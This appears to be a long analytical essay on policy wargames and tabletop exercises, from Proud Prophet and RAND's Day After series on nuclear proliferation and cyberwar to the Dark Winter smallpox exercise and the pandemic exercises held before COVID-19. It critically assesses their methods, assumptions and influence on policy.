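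Johnson's advisers read the results and argued about them, and the sceptics lost. "Ignored" is therefore too strong a word for what the advisers did, although it may be right for Johnson himself. Failure to find the reports in the president's files is weak evidence that anybody hid them from him. He could easily have heard the same arguments from Ball or McCone without being told that they drew on a game.

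### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon played out a global war with the Soviet Union in a game called Proud Prophet. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who served as its chronicler, credits the design to Schelling, who had run the Berlin games in 1961. The players, who included serving commanders, worked from real American war plans. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also took part. This was reportedly the first time the holders of those offices had played in such a game, and the organisers concealed their participation.

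The 1983 game was meant to show how the people with authority over nuclear weapons would decide when several crises reached them at once, and to try out ideas then current in Washington. NATO expected to be outnumbered in Europe and kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. Some strategists hoped that a few limited strikes would show Moscow that the West was serious and persuade it to stop.

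Bracken writes in his 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age* that limited strikes had the opposite effect. The Soviet team treated them as an attack on the nation and answered with a massive salvo, and the Americans replied in kind. By his account, the first exchanges killed half a billion people, and at least as many more were expected to die later of radiation and hunger. The players made little use of measures to calm the crisis. They also found that several of the strategies they were testing required things the forces could not do.

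Bracken claims that this changed American strategy. He argues that Weinberger and Vessey had seen for themselves where the ideas led, and that the administration dropped the most reckless of them and toned down its talk about fighting a nuclear war.

Much of this is hard to check. The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report, but with heavy redactions. According to an article in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, enough material has been released to discuss the game's aims, play and results. But the article relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped to create and run the game, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. Two of these three sources come from people who worked on the game. The declassified record confirms that the game took place and gives some indication of its purpose, but the detailed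 story of the escalation and its effect on Weinberger depends largely on participants' memories.

I would separate the two claims, if only because they need different evidence, and Bracken is a much better witness to one than to the other. --

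## RAND's Day After exercises on nuclear proliferation and cyberspace

In the early 1990s three RAND analysts, Marc Dean Millot, Roger Molander and Peter Wilson, designed an exercise in which every group faced the same crisis whatever it decided. They wanted to find out how the people who shape defence policy in Washington would respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. RAND reused the design in 1995 to study attacks on computer networks, and three decades later to study AGI.

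### Three steps and three memos

The exercise takes about half a day. Groups of roughly six to twelve people play presidential advisers meeting shortly before a National Security Council session. Usually two or three groups work through the same material simultaneously and compare answers.

In the first step, "The Day Of", the players read about a crisis set a few years ahead, just after an important change, such as a government starting to threaten others with nuclear weapons. "The Day After" moves the crisis forward to the aftermath of a disaster, such as a nuclear attack. In the last step, "The Day Before", the players do the backcasting themselves by returning to the present or near future and choosing policies that might prevent such a crisis or limit the damage. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) explain in *Strategic Information Warfare* that they wanted people to draw up an agenda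 while the problems of the first two steps were still fresh, and they cite Samuel Johnson's remark that the prospect of hanging concentrates the mind.

Each step ends with a memo to the president, which the players revise from a draft. The drafts for the 1995 exercise set out objectives and issues, with options to tick and blank lines for additions. A group had about 50 minutes for each of the first two steps and 45 for the third. The chair looked for consensus and, if there was none, took a vote and recorded it. According to the instructions, the players' main job was to give the president a good account of the issues and options, because he would make the decisions.

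The organisers had written the president's decisions in advance. In the first step of the 1995 exercise, players advised him on whether to use electronic attacks against Iran and how to protect networks at home. The second step opened with what he had decided. For example, he had sent the means for electronic attack to the region without demonstrating them, and had given the Saudis secure communications equipment. A group that had recommended an immediate attack faced the same disaster as one that had recommended waiting, so this was a scripted tabletop exercise rather than a wargame.

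### Why they did not run a game

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) explains why the designers rejected four other methods, including a literature review, interviews and a questionnaire. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have made views easy to compare, but the team had no way to draw a random sample, percentages would have suggested more precision than the team could claim, and the answers would have depended too much on the wording of the questions.

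The last of these objections also applies to the method they chose, because a draft memo with options to tick is partly a questionnaire, and its wording can steer a group just as easily. But the group at least argues about the options before choosing, and it can rewrite them.

The fourth method was a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. Millot and colleagues saw its appeal, since players would have to test their views against a concrete situation and against each other. But separate games might go in quite different directions, making it hard to compare the strategies that players chose. Running the games would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the participants.

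Results from free-play games like the one RAND ran in 1956 are hard to compare. Two American teams might start from the same crisis, and one might offer a concession while the other sends troops. By the third move they face opponents in different moods, and nobody can tell whether their later decisions differ because the teams think differently or because their situations differ. If every group meets the same events, disagreements between groups must come from their members and discussions. Organisers can also see whether an opinion recurs across groups, which they could not do with Proud Prophet or any other game played once.

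The Day After exercises gave up the live opponent, the part of a game that Bloomfield had valued most. A scripted Iran cannot exploit a mistake or accept an offer, and it cannot respond to a threat in a way its writers had not thought of. Several groups in the 1995 series argued at length about how the United States could deter further attacks on its networks, but no one was playing the government they hoped to deter. Without that player, the exercises could not produce the kind of surprise that Schelling valued in games.

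The method also never tests the policies the players propose. The disaster happens whatever they advise on "The Day Of", so they cannot learn whether better advice would have averted it. They choose preventive measures on "The Day Before", and then the exercise ends. RAND could have had a second group face the same crisis with those measures in place, which would at least have shown whether the measures changed a president's options.

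### The nuclear series

The Air Force paid for the first study. Its exercises involved 239 people, some of whom took part in more than one of the four scenarios. In the first, central control over the Soviet arsenal broke down and several governments ended up with nuclear weapons (143 participants). In the second, participants considered whether the United States would send forces against a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East (77). In the third, a regional power attacked South Korea, an important American ally, with nuclear weapons (79). In the fourth, two hostile states in South Asia fought a nuclear war (46). Both had newly acquired nuclear weapons, and neither was closely allied with the United States.

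| Institution | Participants |
|---|---|
| RAND | 39 |
| Air Force headquarters staff | 32 |
| Public information organisations, including policy institutes | 30 |
| Other defence consultants | 26 |
| Congress | 20 |
| Other parts of the Defense Department | 17 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 13 |
| State Department and Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 13 |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 |
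| Joint Staff | 6 |
| News media | 5 |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | 4 |
| Others | 21 |
| Total | 239 |

The list of names includes Robert McNamara, who had dismissed the SIGMA games, and Phil Karber, who had helped run Proud Prophet. It also includes a Robert Levine of RAND, presumably the analyst who had argued with Schelling about whether games prove anything.

The participants divided into three schools over the long-term goal. One wanted to keep the existing division between nuclear powers and everyone else but enforce it much more strictly, with security guarantees for countries that felt threatened and tighter controls on exports. Another expected the number of nuclear powers to keep growing and wanted to help new ones make their weapons safe and their command arrangements reliable. The third favoured "virtual abolition", in which the major powers would keep only a handful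 of weapons and the capacity to build more. Giving up most of their arsenals would strengthen their claim to inspect other countries and, if necessary, disarm them by force. Millot and colleagues point out the risk that a government building weapons in secret would need far fewer to match the major powers.

There were also three views about what to do with the Soviet arsenal: gather it all in Russia, share control among the former republics, or accept that more than one republic would keep nuclear weapons and try to make that arrangement stable.

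Participants' views on how to respond to the use of a nuclear weapon depended heavily on the scenario. In the South Asian war, most wanted to stand back and let the fighting burn itself out, which the study calls a "Yellowstone strategy". In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw American interests directly at stake, the dominant view favoured military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. Even there, a few well-hidden mobile missiles made participants far more cautious about sending troops.

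Many of the military participants argued that a large nuclear arsenal no longer brought the United States a net benefit, because the Gulf War had shown what conventional forces could do. Others doubted that conventional forces would always arrive in time, or that allies would find them as reassuring as nuclear weapons. The first group grew steadily as the series went on. The exercises may have changed people's minds, but the scenarios and many of the participants changed too.

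Millot and colleagues write that they "cannot and do not claim that our findings have statistical relevance". They picked the participants deliberately and claim only to have found the schools of thought that would soon dominate the debate in Washington. That claim is reasonable for this method, since a researcher needs to hear a position argued only once to know that it exists.

The summary volume repeatedly reports what "most participants" thought and where there was "consensus" without giving the votes, and such statements depend on who took part. RAND and the Air Force staff together supplied 30 percent of all participants and more than half of those in the Korean exercise. The study concluded that air power was the natural choice to lead an intervention against a nuclear-armed opponent. That may well have been right, but the conclusion would be stronger evidence if fewer participants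 had come from the Air Force.

### A crisis in the year 2000

In January 1995 the Defense Department set up a board on information warfare, a loose term for everything from jamming an enemy's radios to breaking into computers. RAND's task was to help define the problem and involve senior officials and industry. Its team focused on what it called strategic information warfare, in which a country uses computer networks to disrupt another's military operations or damage systems such as telephones, power grids and banks.

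RAND held seven sessions between 9 February and 3 June, with more than 170 participants. It tested the exercise on its own staff in the first two. Later players were more senior, and by 13 May they included four-star officers and industry leaders at chief executive level. Seven teams took part in the last session, at the National Defense University. RAND's accounts give different numbers of sessions, perhaps because some leave out the early tests.

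The team considered four scenarios: an Iranian bid to dominate the Persian Gulf, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian criminal network smuggling nuclear material to Iran, and a revolution in Mexico whose supporters used the internet to discourage American intervention. The Gulf scenario seemed likely to be the most credible to senior officials, who had been through a war there four years earlier. RAND could also adapt a structure for it that had been tested in its nuclear work. The Taiwan scenario would have introduced the threat of a large nuclear war and tempted players to discuss American cyberattacks, a topic the sponsor had asked RAND to avoid as far as possible.

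The crisis begins in May 2000, when a meeting of oil exporters breaks up and Iran mobilises troops. Over the next two weeks, Cairo loses power, and northern California and Oregon lose telephone service. A Saudi refinery explodes. More than 60 people die when a high-speed train in Maryland hits a freight train that somebody has apparently misrouted by computer. The New York stock market has its worst day since 1987. In the second step, an airliner crashes near Chicago after its flight controls malfunction, rebels try to overthrow the Saudi monarchy, and a computer worm appears to have corrupted the database the armed forces use to schedule their deployment. Nobody is sure how much of this is the work of Iran and how much is the work of Americans who oppose intervention.

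Molander and colleagues admit to "purposely bringing together in one concentrated period" the high-end versions of the threats they had come across. They compare this to the military habit of planning for a greater threat than expected, but concede that nobody yet had enough experience in this field to judge what to expect.

The designers also changed the scenario between sessions. In the early versions, Iran's military moves were more blatant and its part in the attacks inside the United States was clearer, and many groups were ready to recommend major military action against it. The designers then toned down the Iranian moves and greatly strengthened the domestic opposition, and many groups found it much harder to recommend anything decisive. This suggests that uncertainty about the attacker can paralyse a government, although the designers were looking for that result. RAND had rejected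 free play because it would make groups hard to compare, but these changes meant that its early and late groups faced different crises.

Some of the study's other findings are circular in a similar way. It reports that the exercises "highlighted" seven features of strategic information warfare, including the difficulty of knowing who is attacking, but the script already included that difficulty. Players complained bitterly about intelligence agencies that could not identify the culprit, when the scenario required those agencies to fail. The complaints are evidence of how officials react to such a failure, but not of how likely it is.

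### Learning or persuasion

Molander and colleagues drew up a scale of eight opinions about the threat, from "Not a problem—not now, not ever" to the belief that a few clever people could quickly bring the United States to its knees. In the great majority of groups, the general view moved towards the more serious end of the scale during the exercise, but participants still did not agree on how serious the threat was.

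*Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), a short RAND summary by Molander, Riddile and Wilson, treats the participants' growing concern as learning, saying they took the danger "far more seriously the more they learned". This view has some merit, since many participants had arrived with little experience of the subject. An officer who had never realised how heavily the armed forces relied on commercial telephone lines learned something true and important, and could check it afterwards. The designers had also tested their list of threats on experts, and they reported that their own worries had grown in the same way as they studied the problem.

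But the scenario would probably have alarmed people even if the danger had been small. Players spent several hours reading about attacks that mostly worked. The background material presented as fact a 1995 assumption that attempts to make the public telephone network safer would largely fail by 2000. Players then saw weeks of disasters, chosen for their severity and packed together. Someone who finds each of these events plausible can easily conclude that the whole sequence is likely, although it would require all of them to happen within about three weeks.

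RAND reports that opinion "appeared" to shift but gives no ratings from before and after, which makes it hard to tell whether participants were responding to what they learned or to the story. RAND could have tested this better by asking each participant privately at the start, at the end and some months later. It could also have given some groups the same technical facts in a briefing without a crisis, and others a crisis in which engineers restored the networks within hours. If the briefing had produced the same shift as the exercise, learning would be the natural explanation. If people had become alarmed only when the trains crashed, the story would explain the shift.

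Both probably happened, and they affected different beliefs. The exercises gave participants good reason to think that certain attacks were possible and that no one in the government was clearly responsible for dealing with them. They gave much weaker evidence of how likely or damaging such attacks would be, which is what most of the eight-point scale was about. The summary that reports the growing alarm also calls the threat "largely a hypothetical problem".

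One of the seven teams in the final session dissented. It concluded that the country could live with some weaknesses in its networks, that their decentralized structure offered protection, and that forceful government action might do harm. The team preferred to rely on companies' own incentives to make their systems safer, and to add tax breaks as encouragement.

### The five recommendations

The study ended with five recommendations. The government should put one office within the Executive Office of the President in charge, and that office should immediately assess the country's vulnerability. The government should work out its role, which would be partly to lead and partly to cooperate with the companies building the networks. National security strategy should cover preparedness for cyberattacks, including a study of whether the country could protect a "minimum essential information infrastructure",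 the smallest set of systems it needed to keep functioning. Military planners should stop assuming that the United States itself would be safe during a war overseas.

Molander and colleagues say that these recommendations "emerged from the exercises". However, the draft memo for the third step already included questions about whether to appoint a lead official, set up a risk assessment and build a minimum infrastructure. In the exercise's imaginary year 2000, that infrastructure already existed, and players spent two steps deciding how to defend it before considering in the third whether it was worth having. One comment sums up how they felt about it: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it."

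Still, players were free to tick "no", and some did. One team thought the minimum infrastructure was neither feasible nor affordable. Players widely agreed that a risk assessment was needed, but not on who should carry it out, and the teams split over whether to bring domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence closer together. The agreement is therefore some evidence of what officials would accept, although RAND chose what they were asked to agree on.

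The Clinton administration soon carried out much of the first two recommendations. In July 1996 it issued Executive Order 13010, which created a commission to study threats to the country's critical infrastructure, including computer attacks. In May 1998 it issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which established a national coordinator for infrastructure protection, who reported to the president through the national security adviser. The other recommendations were mostly to think about an issue, so it is hard to say whether the government followed them.

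How much the exercises contributed to this is uncertain. Senior people from the relevant departments had taken part, and they had a list of proposals ready. But the Oklahoma City bombing of 19 April 1995, three days before one of the sessions, had already led the administration to review how well it protected important buildings and systems. The administration might well have set up the commission without the exercises.

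## Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of 2001

The Oklahoma City bombing also led to the creation of the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which in 2001 paid for an exercise about a smallpox attack on the same city. The exercise, Dark Winter, took place at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June. According to the Center for Health Security's web page *Dark Winter*, the idea came from John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, who wanted to put former senior officials through a national security crisis that began with a biological attack. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University's biodefence centre wrote and ran it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research company. Two years earlier, O'Toole had written *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), a day-by-day account of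 an imaginary outbreak.

Sam Nunn, a former senator from Georgia, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions, former directors of the CIA and the FBI, played their old roles. Frank Keating, who had been governor of Oklahoma since before the Oklahoma City bombing, played himself. Five working journalists, including Judith Miller of the New York Times, questioned the president at a press conference, and about 60 people watched.

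The organisers called Dark Winter a war game, but no team played the attackers, and the news of the epidemic came from a script. It was closer to RAND's Day After exercises than to the political game of the 1950s.

### Three meetings

The final script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), opens on 9 December 2002. The National Security Council has met to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait, and the president tells its members that there is smallpox in Oklahoma City. Somebody released the virus around 1 December, at sites later identified as three shopping malls in three states. Nobody noticed, because people who catch smallpox feel well for the first 9 to 17 days.

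| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | none reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000, including 200 from the vaccine | none |

Keating wanted to promise all 3.5 million Oklahomans a dose within 72 hours, but the whole country had only 12 million doses. The players considered three plans. They could vaccinate only patients' contacts and essential workers, which would leave 8.9 million doses. They could vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities, which would leave 6.1 million, or do that and also send some doses to every state, which would leave 1.4 million. Duffy (2003), who retold the exercise for a magazine, reports that they chose the first plan, which used the fewest doses. It relied on ring vaccination, a method that had helped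 to eradicate smallpox, in which health workers vaccinate each patient's contacts and then the contacts of those people.

Six days later in the scenario, the country had less vaccine left than it would have had under the most generous plan. The controllers explained that political pressure had grown as cases rose, so 9 million doses had gone to fifteen states and 1.75 million to the armed forces. The pressure is plausible, but the players hadn't decided to give in to it. The controllers simply told them the doses had already gone out.

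By the second meeting, hospitals could not cope, two people had died in riots around a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and the governor of Texas was about to stop all travel from Oklahoma. The players had to decide how far to use force. In Duffy's account, they made isolation compulsory for the sick but voluntary for people only exposed, restricted travel, accepted vaccine from Russia and left the National Guard under the governors' command. Keating objected that the governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". Nunn remarked that no federal force could make 300 million people act against their will. The infectious disease centre CIDRAP reports both remarks in *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, its summary of the organisers' 2002 paper, *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*.

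Keating's objection is some of the better evidence the exercise produced, because he was a serving governor saying what he would resist. The organisers' finding that American hospitals had no spare capacity is much weaker, because Inglesby had told the players so on a slide in the first briefing.

By the last meeting, the vaccine had run out. Anonymous letters threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf, and a defector blamed Iraq. The players discussed what to do, and the exercise ended with the epidemic still under way.

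### How many people each case infects

The final briefing contained the figures that made Dark Winter famous. The attack had infected about 3,000 people, and the designers assumed that every patient would infect ten others. They projected 30,000 cases in the second generation by 3 January, 300,000 in the third by 20 January, and 3 million in the fourth by 6 February, with a million deaths. The speaker's notes describe the projection as "highly speculative".

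Published estimates of that multiplier were mostly lower. In *Nature* in December 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach put it at 3.5 to 6 for a modern population before any control measures. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), most of them at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed 3 in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. However, *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites an earlier estimate of 4.52 to 10.1, which gives some support to a figure near 10.

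A later review, *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, examined what actually happened when the disease reached Europe or North America after the Second World War. It counted the people infected by the first patients, who often spread the disease before anyone recognises the outbreak. Across 51 outbreaks, the median was 2 and the range was 0 to 38.

The table below starts each time from Dark Winter's 3,000 infected people and multiplies through three further generations.

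| People each case infects | Second generation | Third | Fourth | Total, including the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 6 (Gani and Leach, upper figure) | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 | 777,000 |
| 3.5 (Gani and Leach, lower figure) | 10,500 | 36,750 | 128,625 | about 179,000 |
| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
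| 2 (median of past outbreaks) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 at first, then 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 93,000 |

Changing the multiplier from 10 to 3 makes the fourth generation 37 times smaller. The last row matters more, I think it is fair to say, than the argument over 10 or 3 that occupied most critics. --

Using the organisers' transmission rate for the first generation of spread, then assuming that isolation holds the epidemic steady, gives fewer cases than assuming a rate of 3 throughout.

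### The organisers' defence

The designers regarded 10 as a conservative choice. Duffy reports that they began with 34 occasions when a traveller had brought smallpox into a country free of it. Of these, 24 fell in winter, when the disease spreads most easily, and six of the 24 most resembled the scenario. In those six, the first patient's infection led to between 10 and 19 second-generation cases. The designers added that Americans travelled a great deal, that few had useful immunity, and that hardly any American doctor had seen the disease.

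The designers also pointed to Yugoslavia in 1972. A pilgrim came home with smallpox and infected 11 people, and about 140 more fell ill before doctors recognised the disease. That is roughly 13 new cases for each of the 11, so the designers had a precedent for tenfold growth in an undetected outbreak. But Tito's government then imposed quarantine and vaccinated the country, and the epidemic stopped after some 35 deaths.

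In Dark Winter, doctors identify smallpox before the second generation falls ill, but the projection still assumes that each later generation is ten times as large as the one before. It doesn't account for the compulsory isolation that the players had ordered. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that at 3 infections per case, quarantine alone could stop an outbreak if health workers removed at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day. The designers could reply that Yugoslavia had vaccine and the fictional United States had used up its supply, but the script has new vaccine arriving within four or five weeks, before the projection reaches 3 million.

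J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, made the same complaint in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. He said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, because they become infectious only when symptoms appear, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had similarly concluded that a new outbreak "would not become explosive".

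Lane's experience does not settle the question either. At Meschede in Germany in 1970, one hospital patient with a cough infected 19 people, including a man who had only stepped into the lobby. With 3,000 people infected at once, a few such patients would raise the average above the median of 2. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* points out that many modern buildings recirculate their air, and that nobody knows how fast the disease would spread in a developed country today.

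Given that much doubt, the designers could have shown the players a range of estimates. Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues (2003), in *Planning for smallpox outbreaks*, later urged modellers to convey their uncertainties accurately to policymakers. In the first briefing, players instead heard that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, more than the designers themselves assumed. For Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, the Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005) gave a figure of 3 new infections per case in the first step of transmission. The figure for the next step was 0.25, to allow for vaccination and other controls, according to exercise material from the Center for Health Security (2022).

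### From the hearing to the vaccination programme

Nunn told a House hearing on 23 July 2001 that the exercise had been only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". The attacks of 11 September came seven weeks later, and that autumn letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Dark Winter therefore had less than three months to influence policy on its own.

The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine before the exercise, and the players heard about the contract in their first briefing. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that by the time of Atlantic Storm, the United States held enough for its whole population. The attacks of 2001 are the most likely reason the country went from a partial stockpile to a complete one, since they showed that somebody was willing to kill large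 numbers of Americans and that somebody could use a biological weapon.

The anthrax letters don't explain the attention to smallpox in particular, since they contained no smallpox and anthrax does not pass from person to person. The exercise probably did contribute to that attention, because it had given officials a detailed picture of a smallpox attack just before they began to worry about one. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to it several times. But the exercise was part of a longer campaign. In *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, Rose attributes the vaccination programme to persistent advocacy and a growing consensus among public health and security specialists, and O'Toole had been writing about smallpox since at least 1999.

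President George W. Bush announced the programme on 13 December 2002. It made vaccination compulsory for about half a million military personnel and sought half a million volunteers among health workers, with plans to eventually reach 10.5 million people. By June 2003, when the civilian campaign petered out, 38,257 health workers had received the vaccine, under 8 percent of the target. This was close to the number Lane had proposed, but he had wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders and wait for an actual case before going further.

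Several hospitals refused to take part because they doubted that an attack was likely and feared that the live virus in the vaccine would infect vulnerable patients. The CDC reported more than 50 heart complications. Dark Winter's briefing had mentioned a risk of serious complications as high as 1 in 5,000, or about 100 cases among half a million volunteers. A nurse deciding whether to accept that risk needed to know how likely an attack was, but the exercise provided no information about that because it began with the attack.

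### Unprepared for what?

The sociologist Andrew Lakoff and Monica Schoch-Spana, an anthropologist who worked at the Johns Hopkins centre, have criticised such exercises for creating a sense of unpreparedness where no data exist. An insurer can estimate the risk of a flood from earlier floods, but there are no records of smallpox attacks on modern cities. Officials who take part in a simulated attack can easily become more alarmed, as RAND's players did about cyberattacks, without learning how likely a real one is.

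The criticism is right about the likelihood of an attack but less fair about the consequences, since there were dozens of past outbreaks to consult and anyone could check that vaccine was in short supply. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Smallpox*, argued that policymakers were still giving too little thought to a competent attack, perhaps with an engineered virus. If they were right, waiting for data would be a poor policy, but 3 million cases would not necessarily be a sensible figure to plan for.

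The anthropologist Ronald Barrett made a different objection in *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006). He argued that the designers had taken much of their epidemiology from the Yugoslav outbreak but left out its social conditions. The outbreak mainly affected Kosovan Albanians, a marginalised group with little access to public health services, and this made it harder to control. Dark Winter's script mentions reports that officials were detaining poor people and people of colour more often than others, but presents this as a civil liberties problem for the attorney general. Barrett thought the exercise directed attention to violence and how to manage it, and away from the conditions that let the disease spread.

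## The pandemic exercises held before COVID-19

Nobody has released smallpox in an American city, so Dark Winter's forecast can't be compared with a real attack. Four later exercises are easier to judge because COVID-19 appeared about ten weeks after the last of them.

| Exercise | Organiser | Disease | Players | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Influenza | More than 950 people from government, health services, local responders and prisons | 200,000 to 400,000 in the UK |
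| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | New pathogen engineered by a fringe group | 10 people playing US government leaders | 150 million worldwide |
| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | H7N9 avian influenza | 19 federal agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many others | 586,000 in the US |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum and Gates Foundation | Coronavirus from pigs | 15 leaders from government, business and public health | 65 million worldwide |

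### The four exercises

Cygnus lasted three days and began in the seventh week of an imaginary "swan flu" that could affect half the population. In the scenario, Britain had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), most players stayed at their usual workplaces and communicated by phone and email. Ministers and officials attended four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The report concluded that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", although one regional health office had assured the imaginary public during the exercise that the country was well prepared and had robust plans. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and many people relied on colleagues' memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009.

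Clade X took one day. The players were former senior officials and a serving congresswoman, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018), whose staff gave them briefings and injects during simulated National Security Council meetings. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, about a later replay, describes the pathogen as moderately contagious and moderately lethal. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* reports that the simulated death toll reached that figure because nobody had developed a vaccine within 20 months. The first of the organisers' six recommendations, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Implications of Clade X for National Policy*, was to develop the ability to produce vaccines and drugs for a new disease within months. The centre wrote that document as background material for the exercise, so the recommendation is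 better read as an opinion the organisers already held than as something they learned from the players.

Crimson Contagion was much larger. HHS held two tabletop exercises and a seminar before the main event, which ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 and involved more than 35 real emergency operations centres. In the scenario, tourists fall ill in China and carry the virus home, and the first American case is in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 7.7 million to need hospital treatment. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department had neither the powers nor the money to lead the response, and that the country could not make enough of the supplies it would need.

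Event 201 took place in New York on 18 October 2019. In its scenario, a virus spread from pigs to farm workers in South America. Eric Toner, the project director, called the virus "basically SARS on steroids" in Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic*. The players formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board" and, according to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, discussed medical countermeasures, trade and travel, finance, and communications. The organisers concluded that governments would need to work with companies to limit the economic and social damage.

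### What the exercises got right

Crimson Contagion's findings about authority closely matched later events. Official plans put HHS in charge of the federal response to a pandemic, but the department could not give other agencies orders or readily pay them for their help. Players were unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster relief, covered a pandemic. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) both sent briefings to the White House, which left people unsure whose version was official. In 2020 HHS led the response at first. On 13 March, with the epidemic already spreading, President Donald Trump settled the legal question by declaring an emergency under the Stafford Act, and within a week FEMA had taken over the coordination.

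The report estimated that HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified a new pandemic strain, because any delay would let other countries buy the available supplies first. Congress approved its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, in early March 2020, about six weeks after the first confirmed American case.

HHS also accurately warned of a shortage of protective equipment. It reported that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, needles and syringes, and that imports would not fill the gap. States in the exercise did not know how to request supplies from the federal government and questioned why it turned some requests down. In the spring of 2020 American hospitals reused masks, and states bid against one another for new ones.

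Britain had also received warnings about equipment from several exercises. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, as saying that equipment never ran out nationally but that "in individual places there were shortages". Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the inquiry that it had been hard to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly.

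School closures in Crimson Contagion only partly matched those during COVID-19. In the exercise, states closed schools at different times, which confused the players and caused problems for whole communities. In March 2020, nearly every state closed its schools within about two weeks, and the most bitter disputes came later, over when to reopen them. The exercise could not cover reopening because it lasted four days and was set during the early growth of an epidemic.

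The National Health Service (NHS) planned to free hospital beds in a severe pandemic by moving patients into social care, but during Cygnus local responders doubted that the care system could support them. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a coronavirus test. The risk that these patients could bring the virus with them turned out to be a greater danger than the lack of capacity that had worried the responders.

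The projected death tolls are a poor guide to how good the exercises were. Crimson Contagion projected 586,000 deaths in the United States. The country passed that number in 2021, but from a different disease and over a longer period than a typical influenza wave. Event 201 projected 65 million deaths in 18 months, which Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* called "likely far too high" in the early months of the real pandemic. Hallett puts reported deaths worldwide at just over 7 million by March 2024, but adds that the true number is probably far higher.

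Most of the accurate findings concerned problems that already existed in 2016 or 2019, such as unclear laws, old plans and a shortage of factories. A patient official could have checked for these without an exercise. Some findings were not new. HHS says Crimson Contagion "reaffirmed" confusion about the Stafford Act from earlier events in the series. The exercises still helped by making hundreds of organisations run into the same gaps at the same time. But their accuracy about institutions gives little reason to trust their predictions of how an epidemic will behave.

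### What the exercises left out

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". No exercise in any of its four nations had tested the response to an epidemic or pandemic of a new infectious disease rather than influenza, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told her inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

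Cygnus could hardly have tested such measures, since it began when the virus was already widespread. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), a record of parliamentary business, ministers said when they released the report that the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. The starting point reflected the 2011 national influenza strategy, which in Hallett's view treated mass infection as inevitable and aimed mainly to manage the casualties.

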